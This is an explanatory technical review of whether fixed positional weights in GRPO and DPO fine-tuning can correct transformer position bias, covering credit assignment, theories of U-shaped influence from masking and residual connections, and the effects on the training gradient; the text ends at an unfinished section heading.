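# Fixed positional weights as a correction for transformer position bias in fine-tuning

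## Credit assignment, positional bias and fixed positional weights

Large language models read and write text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that build a representation of each token by drawing on other tokens in the text, a process called attention. A transformer's output depends on both what a text contains and where in the text it appears. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, describe this positional bias as a preference for tokens at certain input positions regardless of their meaning. To isolate it, they slide a window across a text so that the same words pass through every position, and any difference in a word's influence comes from its position. The best-known pattern is U-shaped, where the beginning (primacy) and end (recency)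 of a text have extra influence and the middle has little. The severity and even the shape of the bias vary with the model and the task.

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a general-purpose model into an assistant or a better problem solver. Some fine-tuning methods multiply the training signal on each token by a weight that depends only on the token's position and that designers choose by hand before training. Designers sometimes cite positional bias as the reason. It is not obvious that these weights can correct the bias, because the evidence for it mostly concerns how models process input, while the weights affect how models learn to generate output.

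### From one score to an update on every token

In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a scorer rates it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a math problem, the scorer can be a program that checks the final answer. No such program exists for essays or advice, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when response 1 scores two points higher.

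Whether a program or a reward model scores a response, the result is usually one number for the whole response. Training needs a more detailed signal, because a language model learns by making particular tokens more or less likely in particular contexts. Credit assignment means deciding how much each token or step contributed to the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that a solution to an easy school problem runs to about 500 tokens, a solution to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000, and a model working as an agent with tools routinely processes 100,000 or more before anyone knows whether the task succeeded.

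The advantage assigns credit by measuring how much better a response or token did than a baseline. In Zhang's notation, the advantage of token $t$ is $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the expected reward given the text so far and $Q$ is the expected reward once the model has also chosen its next token. Training makes a response or token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. $V$ is unknown at each of several thousand points, so PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older standard algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

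Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. To get a response's advantage, take its reward, subtract the average reward of all the responses, and divide by their standard deviation:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If the model writes four solutions and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. When all four solutions are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

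Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the resulting update as a sum over tokens, in simplified notation

$$u = \sum_g \sum_t A_g \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{g,t}).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$ to make token $a_{g,t}$ more likely, and the advantage $A_g$ sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so when a solution sets a problem up correctly but gets the last step wrong, its advantage is negative and training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Zhang calls this uniform advantage "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter responses.

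Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes out the DPO loss token by token. In this form, the loss adds up one log-probability ratio per token and gives each a weight of 1.

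### Weights that depend only on position

GRPO and DPO therefore both have an obvious place for a per-token weight. A positional prior is a factor $w(t)$ on the training signal of token $t$ that depends only on $t$ and perhaps on the response's length $T$. In GRPO it multiplies the advantage $A$, and in DPO it multiplies the token's log-probability ratio.

A measured weight, by contrast, comes from the models or the response during training. For example, in *DeepSeekMath*'s GRPO variant with a process reward model, the reward model scores each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after it. Singh and colleagues test another method, which cuts a solution at five points, has the model finish it several times from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the success rate. These continuations made up 91% of all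 the tokens generated in their main setting. A positional prior takes almost no computation, which explains a good part of its appeal.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also uses measured weights, but its account of how weights divide an update applies to fixed ones. Plain GRPO gives each position a share $1/T$ of the response's update. Multiplying these shares by positive weights that average 1 changes how the update is divided among positions but preserves the sign and average size of the advantage. A positive prior therefore can't turn a discouraged response into an encouraged one.

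Plain GRPO and DPO already use the flat shape, $w(t) = 1$. This is also a choice of weights, though nobody has to justify it.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of decaying weights. Its temporal-decay version of DPO multiplies the term for token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

Weights that rise toward the end of a response are often a side effect. PPO commonly uses a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to balance the final reward against the critic's running estimates. People set it below 1 to reduce noise, not because they think later tokens deserve more weight. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that the final reward reaches token $t$ multiplied by $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common value, a token 100 places before the end receives about 0.6% of that reward. *Best Practice Critic Optimization*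 (2026) notes that early tokens still get a signal, but it consists mostly of the critic's estimates and their errors. Its remedy is to move $\lambda$ closer to 1 as responses get longer, so that the first token's share of the final reward stays about the same at any length.

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, bring the same idea to GRPO on purpose. One of their variants multiplies token $t$'s loss by the running sum $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^t$, which with $\lambda = 0.99$ starts at 1 and climbs toward 100. In the description of *Learning When to Think* (2026), later tokens get larger updates while the sign still comes from the group's outcome. They also propose a U-shaped profile, which they call "both". Seen from the last token of a response, it is $\max(\lambda^t, \lambda^{T-t})$: full weight at the two ends and little between. (The full method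 adds up one such profile for every token written, and the total need not be a U.)

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (TI-DPO; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights tokens with an inverted U, a bell curve centered on the middle of the response with a standard deviation of a quarter of the response's length. It blends this curve with a measured score based on gradients.

The table shows these weight shapes for a 200-token response, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 0.98 for illustration and the weights not rescaled to average 1.

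| Shape | $w(t)$ | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decaying | $\gamma^t$ | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Rising | $\lambda^{T-t}$ | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1 |
| U-shaped | $\max(\lambda^t, \lambda^{T-t})$ | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Hump | bell curve around $T/2$ | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |

### Three things called position

"Position" in this literature can mean where a passage appears in the text a model reads. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The assistant is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages than if it is in the middle. All findings about the U-shape concern position in this sense.

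Position can also mean a response's slot in a judge's prompt. A pairwise judge is a language model that receives two responses and must say which is better. Developers use such judges to rank models and to label training data. If a judge compares two cover letters and picks whichever comes first, even after their order is reversed, it fails a swap test. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measures the share of pairs on which a judge chooses the same slot in both orders. Position here refers to the order of the candidates, whether each is a single line or several pages. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise defines position bias in judges as favoring a response for its location in the prompt rather than its quality.

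The last kind of position is a token's place in the response being trained, which is the only kind $w(t)$ depends on. For example, a model drafts an email that answers the question politely in its first line but gives the wrong meeting date in its last, and the email gets a poor score. A positional prior sets how strongly training pushes against the opening and the date using only where they appear in the email.

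TI-DPO gives extra weight to tokens in the middle of a response to "rectify this intrinsic architectural bias". As evidence, it cites a finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that models make poor use of information in the middle of long inputs. That finding is about how models read an input, whereas TI-DPO's weights apply to the response a model is trained to write. The two may be connected, since a model writing its 300th token is also reading the 299 before it, and the middle of a response might therefore get a weaker training signal. But this would still have to be shown for response tokens. DPO's loss already gives the middle tokens the same weight as the rest, and a model can overlook a passage when reading without having learned badly how to write it.

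A reward model that attends mostly to the opening and closing of a response creates a different problem, because its score is biased before any token is weighted. GRPO computes the advantage $A$ from that score, and a positive weight $w(t)$ changes how $A$ is distributed across tokens but not which response scored higher.

### Two reasons for a positional prior

One reason to weight by position is that some positions matter more to the outcome. Shao and colleagues argue this for early tokens and give them more weight. They compared models before and after DPO and found that predictions had changed most at the start of responses and less at later positions. They also found that models were already confident about later tokens, which leaves less room for improvement there, and they argue that a good opening gives the rest of the response a better foundation. But by their own measurement, DPO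 was already changing early tokens the most. Someone who regarded that as a distortion would have chosen a weight that rises with position instead. The decaying weight may still be a good idea, but it assumes that early tokens matter more, and it adds to the existing imbalance.

The other reason for a positional prior is that the architecture distorts the training signal by position, so uniform weights don't produce a uniform signal. TI-DPO gives this reason, and it is the only one under which the prior corrects a bias. It also sets a stricter requirement, because if the architecture scales the signal on token $t$ by $b(t)$, the weight must be roughly proportional to $1/b(t)$. If $b(t)$ is U-shaped, the weights should be hump-shaped, since U-shaped weights would compound the distortion. Weights fixed before training must therefore be based on the right $b(t)$ for every model and response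 length they are used with.

Some theory supports the view that position bias is a distortion. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives primacy from causal masking, the rule that a token may draw only on tokens before it, and recency from residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward from layer to layer. But *Lost in the Middle* (2025) produced a U-shape by choosing what models had to remember during training, and interprets such effects as adaptation to the task. A U-shape in a model's behavior therefore doesn't prove that anything needs fixing, especially since people often put the important things first and last.

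Parthasarathi and colleagues' motive fits neither description well. GRPO estimates its baseline from the prompt alone, and that estimate becomes less accurate later in the response. The final reward, however, varies less once more of the response is known. Since early and late tokens each have a source of error, they try weighting the two equally. This argument concerns the reliability of GRPO's estimates and would apply equally to a network with no positional bias.

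### What would count as removing the bias

Testing how a fixed positional weight in training affects a model's positional bias requires measuring the bias before and after training, using the same content in different positions. The test also needs an otherwise identical run with flat weights for comparison, since fine-tuning alone may shift the bias.

In an invented example, a model finds a fact 80% of the time when the fact is at the beginning or end of a document and 60% of the time when it is in the middle. If training with a positional weight brings all three figures to 78%, the weight has removed the bias. If the ends rise to 88% and the middle falls to 50%, it has reinforced the bias. If the middle rises to 80% and the ends fall to 60%, it has relocated the bias, because the gap is just as large but now favors the middle. Bias has also relocated when a judge that used to favor the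 first slot now favors the second, or when it treats the slots alike but has begun to favor the longer response. A test that measures only position would miss the shift to length.

A correction also has to preserve accuracy while it narrows the gap between positions. A judge that calls every pair a tie passes every swap test, and a model that finds a fact 40% of the time wherever it appears in the input has no positional bias, even if it is less accurate than the model it replaced.

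Most papers that propose a positional prior report scores on general benchmarks. These scores can show that a weight helped but not why, because they would rise whether the weight correctly emphasized the important positions or cancelled a distortion.

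## Why transformers favor the beginning and end of a text

The U-shape became widely known through *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models answered best when the document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. The same pattern appeared when models had to look up a value in a long data file, and no model in the study used information equally well from every position.

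These experiments measured accuracy, so they couldn't show which part of a model caused the U-shape. Theorists have since derived much of it from the architecture. Their results describe how much each token influences a prediction, not whether the prediction is right.

### Where position enters the computation

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention updates every token's representation with a weighted average of representations from the layer below. To set the weights, the layer computes a query vector for the token it is updating and a key vector for each token that might contribute. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

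Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two operations in a transformer change their output when the same documents are reordered. One is the causal mask, which stops a token from drawing on later tokens. The other is position encoding. The most popular kind, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates each token's query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them, and the score tends to fall as that distance grows.

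These two operations have opposite effects. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents to read, then repeated the test with attention between documents switched off. The comparison suggested that the mask generally favors distant documents and RoPE generally favors nearby ones.

Residual connections pass part of every token's signal through each layer unchanged, regardless of the token's position, so they aren't one of the two causes of position bias. They benefit the last token only because the model predicts the next token from the last token's representation.

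### Why masking favors early tokens

A single causally masked layer need not favor any position, since the last token can spread its attention evenly over the whole text. The imbalance starts in the second layer, where the last token attends to representations that already contain information from earlier tokens. The first token contributes to all of these representations, while the last token contributes only to its own. Early tokens therefore reach the final prediction by more routes, and each further layer multiplies the number of routes.

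Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove how far this goes in a network that has attention but no residual connections. Softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so in each layer every token takes at least some small share $\varepsilon$ of its content from the first token. The first token can draw only on itself, so influence that reaches it never leaves. At layer $t$, the influence of the token at position $j$ is at most

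$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^t,$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. This bound shrinks toward zero for every token except the first. With enough layers, the first token would determine the whole prediction.

Trained models with as many as 80 layers do nothing of the kind, and position encoding doesn't explain why. Wu and colleagues also analyze a decay mask, an encoding that lowers a score by a fixed amount $m$ for each token of distance. (ALiBi, a common alternative to RoPE, works this way.) Up to constant factors, the influence of a token $x$ places back is then

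$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes between the two tokens, and the exponential is the penalty for distance. Their product peaks at $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. For $t = 24$ and $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 228 tokens back, and doubling $m$ brings it to about 108. Adding layers moves the peak toward the beginning of the text, while stronger decay moves it toward the end. The product always has a single peak, so it can't form a U, which needs a peak at each end. RoPE creates the same opposition between depth and decay, but its decay is much gentler.

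Wu and colleagues then trained small attention-only networks to look up one of eight items in a sequence. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favored early positions more, whichever encoding they used. A U-shaped bias toward both ends appeared only in networks with a position encoding, and only when the training data always put the right item first or last. The U-shaped bias therefore came from the data, whereas their theory had derived a bias toward early positions from the architecture.

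### How residual connections favor the last token

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections back to the analysis. In each layer, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the signal that goes through attention, and the rest passes through unchanged. Under mild assumptions about attention, the paper proves that masking moves influence toward the beginning as layers accumulate, and that a smaller $\lambda$ moves it toward the end. Encodings that favor nearby tokens also move it toward the end.

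A four-token text is enough to show the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose there are two layers, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After the first layer, token 1's representation comes entirely from token 1, token 2's comes half from each of the first two tokens, and so on up to token 4's, which comes a quarter from each of the four. In the second layer, token 4 averages these four representations. Token 1's influence on the result is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14)/4 = 0.521$, while token 4's own influence is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.063$.

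If half of each layer's signal passes through the residual connection, a quarter of the total skips attention in both layers and stays with token 4. Half goes through attention once and spreads evenly over the four tokens. The remaining quarter goes through attention twice and follows the uneven pattern above. Token 4 gets $0.25 + 0.125 + 0.016 = 0.391$ and token 1 gets $0.125 + 0.130 = 0.255$.

| Layers | Share through the residual | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
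|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | half | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 5 | half | 0.588 | 0.208 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| 24 | half | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The second row is a U, but the U disappears as layers are added. With the same half-and-half split, the last token has lost its advantage by the fifth layer, and at 24 layers the first token has nearly all the influence, much as in the attention-only theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove more generally that later tokens keep some influence if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers stays finite as the network gets deeper. If the sum grows without limit, as it does when $\lambda$ is always one half, all the influence shifts to the first token. Whether a residual connection preserves the influence of later tokens therefore depends on how much of the signal it carries in each layer.

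These forces also don't always produce a U-shaped pattern. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions but gives the middle token about 84% of the influence. In this example, the last token draws almost entirely on the middle one, which draws almost entirely on itself.

### A formula for the untrained network

Herasimchyk and colleagues measure $\lambda$ in trained models. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Borun Chowdhury objects that calling the result a property of the architecture is then partly circular, because training has already shaped the measured values. He instead uses a network with random weights. Its queries and keys are unrelated, so the scores are close to zero and attention is close to uniform, as in the four-token example but on a larger scale.

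Chowdhury writes a token's position as a fraction $x$ of the text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. With $H$ layers and the same share $\alpha$ going through attention in each, the influence on the last token has the density

$$\rho(x) = w_0\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\frac{(-\ln x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}, \qquad w_r = \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}.$$

Here $w_r$ is the share of the signal that goes through attention in exactly $r$ of the layers. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those layers, and the powers of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ give the weight of each choice. The first term is the signal that skips attention in every layer, and $\delta$ puts all of it at the last token. In the sum, the fraction after $w_r$ is the shape that $r$ rounds of averaging produce. For $r = 1$ it equals 1 everywhere, which is the even spread of a single layer. For larger $r$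 it falls to zero at the end of the text and grows without limit toward the beginning.

With two layers and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the formula gives a spike of 0.25 on the last token plus a curve, $0.5 - 0.25\ln x$. The curve is 1.08 a tenth of the way into the text, 0.67 in the middle and 0.53 at the nine-tenths mark. It keeps falling until the last token, so the rise at the end of the U is only one token wide. Herasimchyk and colleagues criticize the formula for this, because the trained models they measured have broader profiles.

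RoPE does not contribute to position bias in an untrained network. Rotating a random vector that has no preferred direction gives another random vector of the same kind, so the attention scores look the same with or without RoPE. Any recency bias that RoPE adds arises during training.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$, which for 24 layers is about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. This exaggerates the dip. The factorial applies to signal that goes through attention in every layer, and signal that goes through attention only a few times fills in most of the dip. In an untrained network, Chowdhury measured a peak roughly 100 times the trough.

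### Tests on untrained and trained models

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, using random weights and a text of 2,048 tokens. He measured a token's influence by its gradient, meaning how much a slight change to that token's input would change the output at the last position. The Spearman correlation between formula and measurement was 0.99, where 1 would mean that both rank the positions identically. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as the profiles with and without it also had a correlation of 0.99. Untrained versions of GPT-2, which uses an older position encoding, showed the same U-shaped profile.

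Chowdhury then compared the random network with the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts. The U remained after pretraining, but the ratio of peak to trough rose from about 100 to about 1,000, and the right arm widened to cover the last 10–15% of the text. The trained model's profile also had sharp spikes. To find out what caused them, he joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents without marking the joins. The spikes appeared at the joins in the trained model but not in the random one, so the trained model had learned to respond to a change of document. A weight that depends only on position can't cancel effects like these, because they move with the content.

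A U-shaped bias that persists after training is consistent with the architectural explanation but doesn't prove it. The model may have learned to favor both ends from its training text, as did the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on lopsided data. Chowdhury also argues that models learn more slowly from tokens in the middle, because gradients travel back along the same paths that carry influence forward. This argument holds for a loss on the last token, but ordinary pretraining computes a loss for every token, and each token is the last one in its own prediction.

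Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, for 30 settings in all. In each setting, they predicted the influence profile in three ways and compared each prediction with the profile measured from gradients. They defined error as the average distance that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement, as a fraction of the text's length. The average error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with $\lambda$ measured separately in each layer.

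Gradients are only one way to measure influence, so the researchers repeated the test by blanking out one token at a time and recording how the prediction changed. The theory's average error was 0.10, compared with 0.64 for the attention-only theory. The researchers also made the attention updates of six models 20% weaker or stronger. The theory predicts that weaker attention shifts influence from the beginning to the end, and that stronger attention does the reverse. All 24 measured shifts were in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, weakening attention raised the last 26 positions' share of influence by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a predicted 5.3.

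How much of this success is due to the architecture depends on the model. For the five models that use ALiBi, the prediction uses only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured $\lambda$. For the five RoPE models, it also uses the models' own attention patterns, averaged over many texts, because removing the content of the queries and keys would remove RoPE's signal too. The RoPE results therefore show that the theory describes trained models well, but not that the architecture would produce the same profile regardless of training.

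### Influence layer by layer, and attention sinks

These tests follow influence from the input to the final output. Rahimi and colleagues instead measured how much each position contributes at every layer in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. Using windows of ten words, they found that the last two positions accounted for 30–40% of the total in early layers, compared with 20% under an even split, and for nearly all of it in the final layer. Primacy was weaker and peaked in early layers, where the first two positions accounted for more than 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo but less in Phi-2. The profiles had correlations above 0.99 across texts and hardly changed when the words were scrambled. With 50-word windows, contributions from the middle dipped more clearly.

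Recency that grows with depth is compatible with what Wu and colleagues proved, although it looks like the opposite. In the upper layers, the last token's representation already contains information from earlier tokens, and at the top layer the model computes its output from that representation alone. Some of what counts as recency in the upper layers is therefore early content that has already moved into the last token's representation.

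The profiles also depend on the kind of word. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a stronger recency bias than nouns and verbs, which had a stronger primacy bias. A single curve over positions averages out these differences.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the other tokens' attention regardless of its meaning. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask, arguing that a token becomes a sink if every other token attends to it, directly or through intermediate tokens. This accounts for two earlier observations. In models where each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink is still the first token of the whole text, not the first in the window. When the mask lets all tokens attend to a shared opening passage, every token in that passage becomes a sink. Wu and colleagues reproduced both patterns in small networks, using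 data with no positional bias.

The concentration of attention in a sink has to come from training, though the mask may explain why the sink forms on the first token. Chowdhury calls the primacy in his formula the true origin of attention sinks, but attention in his untrained network is uniform, so no token receives extra attention in any layer. The first token has extra influence there because it has more routes to the output.

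### From influence to accuracy

Neither theory predicts how often a model will miss something in the middle of a text. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work, and Chowdhury says he doesn't treat his gradients as a measure of retrieval accuracy. A model may find a fact in text that has little influence on it, or may be strongly influenced by irrelevant text.

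In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a school math problem in the middle or at the end of a longer text. When the rest of the text was solved math problems and the total length was 64,000 tokens, moving the problem from the end to the middle lowered accuracy by 94 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 88 for MiMo-v2-Flash, but did not lower it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Three of four newer models stayed within 6 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. Causal masks and residual connections are standard in models like these, so their presence can't explain why accuracy drops sharply in one model and not in another.

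The four newer models still lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems came without solutions. Part of that loss may come from confusion about which problem to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Each condition had only 50 problems. None put the target problem at the beginning, so the results show weaker performance in the middle but not a U-shaped curve.

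Models also differ in which end they favor. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that most models did best with recent material, while some, such as Llama-3, favored the beginning. On long inputs, many did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. The task also matters. In *MGAL* (2026), another long-text benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models peaked in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The paper attributes that peak to models matching surface cues rather than understanding the middle better. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through 16,000 tokens of text and found that their position made little difference to how safely GPT-oss-120b responded. A weight curve that fits one of these models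 or tasks would be wrong for another.

Training can reduce the weakness. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text, which largely overcame the model's loss of information in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through further pretraining on long texts. The model was especially poor at first at predicting answers 30–80% of the way through a text, but improved substantially as training went on. Both papers changed the training data but not the architecture, which fits Chowdhury's own statement that the bias is not insurmountable. He lists weighting the loss by position as one way that might overcome the bias, but he doesn't test that method.

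## What a positional weight does to the training gradient

Some effects of weighting the loss by position follow from algebra alone. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the update with flat weights from the policy gradient theorem, a formula for how a model's expected reward changes with its parameters. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, the theorem multiplies every token's gradient by the same return. Apart from GRPO's normalizing steps, the update with flat weights therefore follows the gradient of the expected reward, and updates with other weights generally don't.

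A positional prior changes the update to

$$u_w = \sum_g \sum_t w(t)\,A_g\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{g,t}\mid s_{g,t}),$$

where the prefix $s_{g,t}$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Any step below without a named source is an original derivation, and its numerical examples are invented.

### A biased score stays biased

Suppose a judge's preference for the first slot adds an error $e$ to a response's correct advantage $A^*$. The coefficient on token $t$ is then $w(t)A^* + w(t)e$. The positional weight $w(t)$ scales both terms equally, so the ratio of error to correct advantage is the same at every token, for any $w$.

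If the judge prefers the worse of two cover letters because it came first, training reinforces every sentence of that letter. A U-shaped weight reinforces its greeting and sign-off the most. Only a negative weight could make training discourage the worse letter, but it would also discourage the better letter whenever the judge chose correctly.

A positional weight has the same limit when the verdict is correct but noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a response's advantage into contributions from individual tokens. Each token's update then contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which in a long response can vary much more than its own. A positional weight scales the whole sum, so it can shrink updates at positions where noise usually dominates, but it can't separate signal from noise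 at any one token.

### What each token reads

The U-shape concerns how strongly a prediction depends on the tokens before it. Let $e_j$ be the vector that represents token $j$ at the model's input. The effect of that token on the weighted training signal at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_j}\Big[w(t)\,A\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] = w(t)\,A\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial e_j}.$$

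The factor $w(t)A$ cancels when we compare how much the model draws on two earlier tokens. If it draws three times as much on the first token as on the tenth, the ratio is still three to one in the weighted update.

Each token's total influence over all predictions does change, because the weights make some positions count more than others. In the four-token network without residual connections, token 1 supplies 52% of the influence on the last position and an average of 72% over all four positions. Weighting the positions by 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 lowers that average to 64%. Token 1 has the largest share at every position, so no positive weights could give another token a larger average share.

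To counteract the reading bias directly, a weight would have to depend on both the attending position and the position it attends to. A positional prior depends only on the attending position. Training may still change how the model distributes attention, because the update also alters the parameters that control it, but $w(t)$ does not steer that change toward the neglected tokens.

### Learning speed and shared parameters

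If a model stores separate parameters for every possible prefix, learning about one prefix never affects another. For this tabular case, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) prove in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* that training with exact knowledge of how good each action is reaches the best policy under any weighting of the states (here, prefixes), provided that the weights on each state add up to infinity over training. A prefix determines its own position, so $w(t)$ multiplies all the weights on that prefix by one positive constant. This leaves an infinite sum infinite, so training still reaches the same best policy.

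A positional weight changes the speed of training. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as the least-trained relevant state accumulates weight. With a decay of $\gamma = 0.98$, the last token of a 200-token response needs about 56 times as many updates as the first to accumulate the same weight. If training stops early, the remaining errors will mostly be in late tokens.

Real models share parameters among prefixes, so a positional weight can change where training ends up. Suppose a single parameter controls how often a model hedges in both halves of an answer. Hedging in the first half raises the reward by 1, and hedging in the second half lowers it by 2. With flat weights, the two effects add up to −1, and training removes the habit. Weights of 1.6 on the first half and 0.4 on the second also average 1 and keep the sign of every token's credit, but the sum becomes $1.6 - 0.8 = +0.8$.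 Training then strengthens the habit until the model always hedges, which is the worst policy available to it.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove a similar result for a common omission in reinforcement learning. When later rewards count for less, the policy gradient theorem puts a factor $\gamma^t$ on step $t$, which many algorithms leave out. In one of their examples, where the same parameter controls the choice in every state, training ends at the worst possible policy without the factor and at the best with it.

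They also show that the altered update need not be the gradient of any function. Their proof uses an example that applies directly to positional weights. A model makes two choices, each with its own parameter, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The altered update is then exactly the ordinary policy gradient with a weight of $\gamma$ on the first choice and 1 on the second. If this update were a true gradient, its two cross-derivatives would be equal, but they differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$. So in general, a designer cannot write down an alternative reward that the weighted training maximizes. The training can still work, and in this example it learns both choices.

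A large network lies somewhere between the table and the single shared parameter. Laroche and Tachet des Combes say their theory doesn't cover it, but conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the worst cases. Given enough training, a model could learn both to hedge in openings and not to hedge in endings. In a short fine-tuning run, the weight has more influence on which of the two it learns.

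### Why DPO is different

In GRPO the reward comes from outside, and the weight only affects how the model responds to it. DPO has no outside reward. Its loss treats a log-probability ratio as the response's reward, so a weight inside that ratio changes the reward itself to

$$r_w(y) = \beta \sum_t w(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The decay factor of Shao and colleagues is a weight of this kind.

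Suppose two responses differ only in their last token, 75% of people prefer the first response, and $\beta$ is 1. With flat weights, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of the preferred token against the other are three times their value in the reference model. With a weight of 0.5 on the last token, the implied reward counts only half of the change in log-odds, so the odds have to rise ninefold. The lower weight slows learning at that position at first but leads to a larger change in the end. Positional weights therefore change DPO's best policy but not GRPO's when every prefix has separate parameters.

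### How response length leaks in

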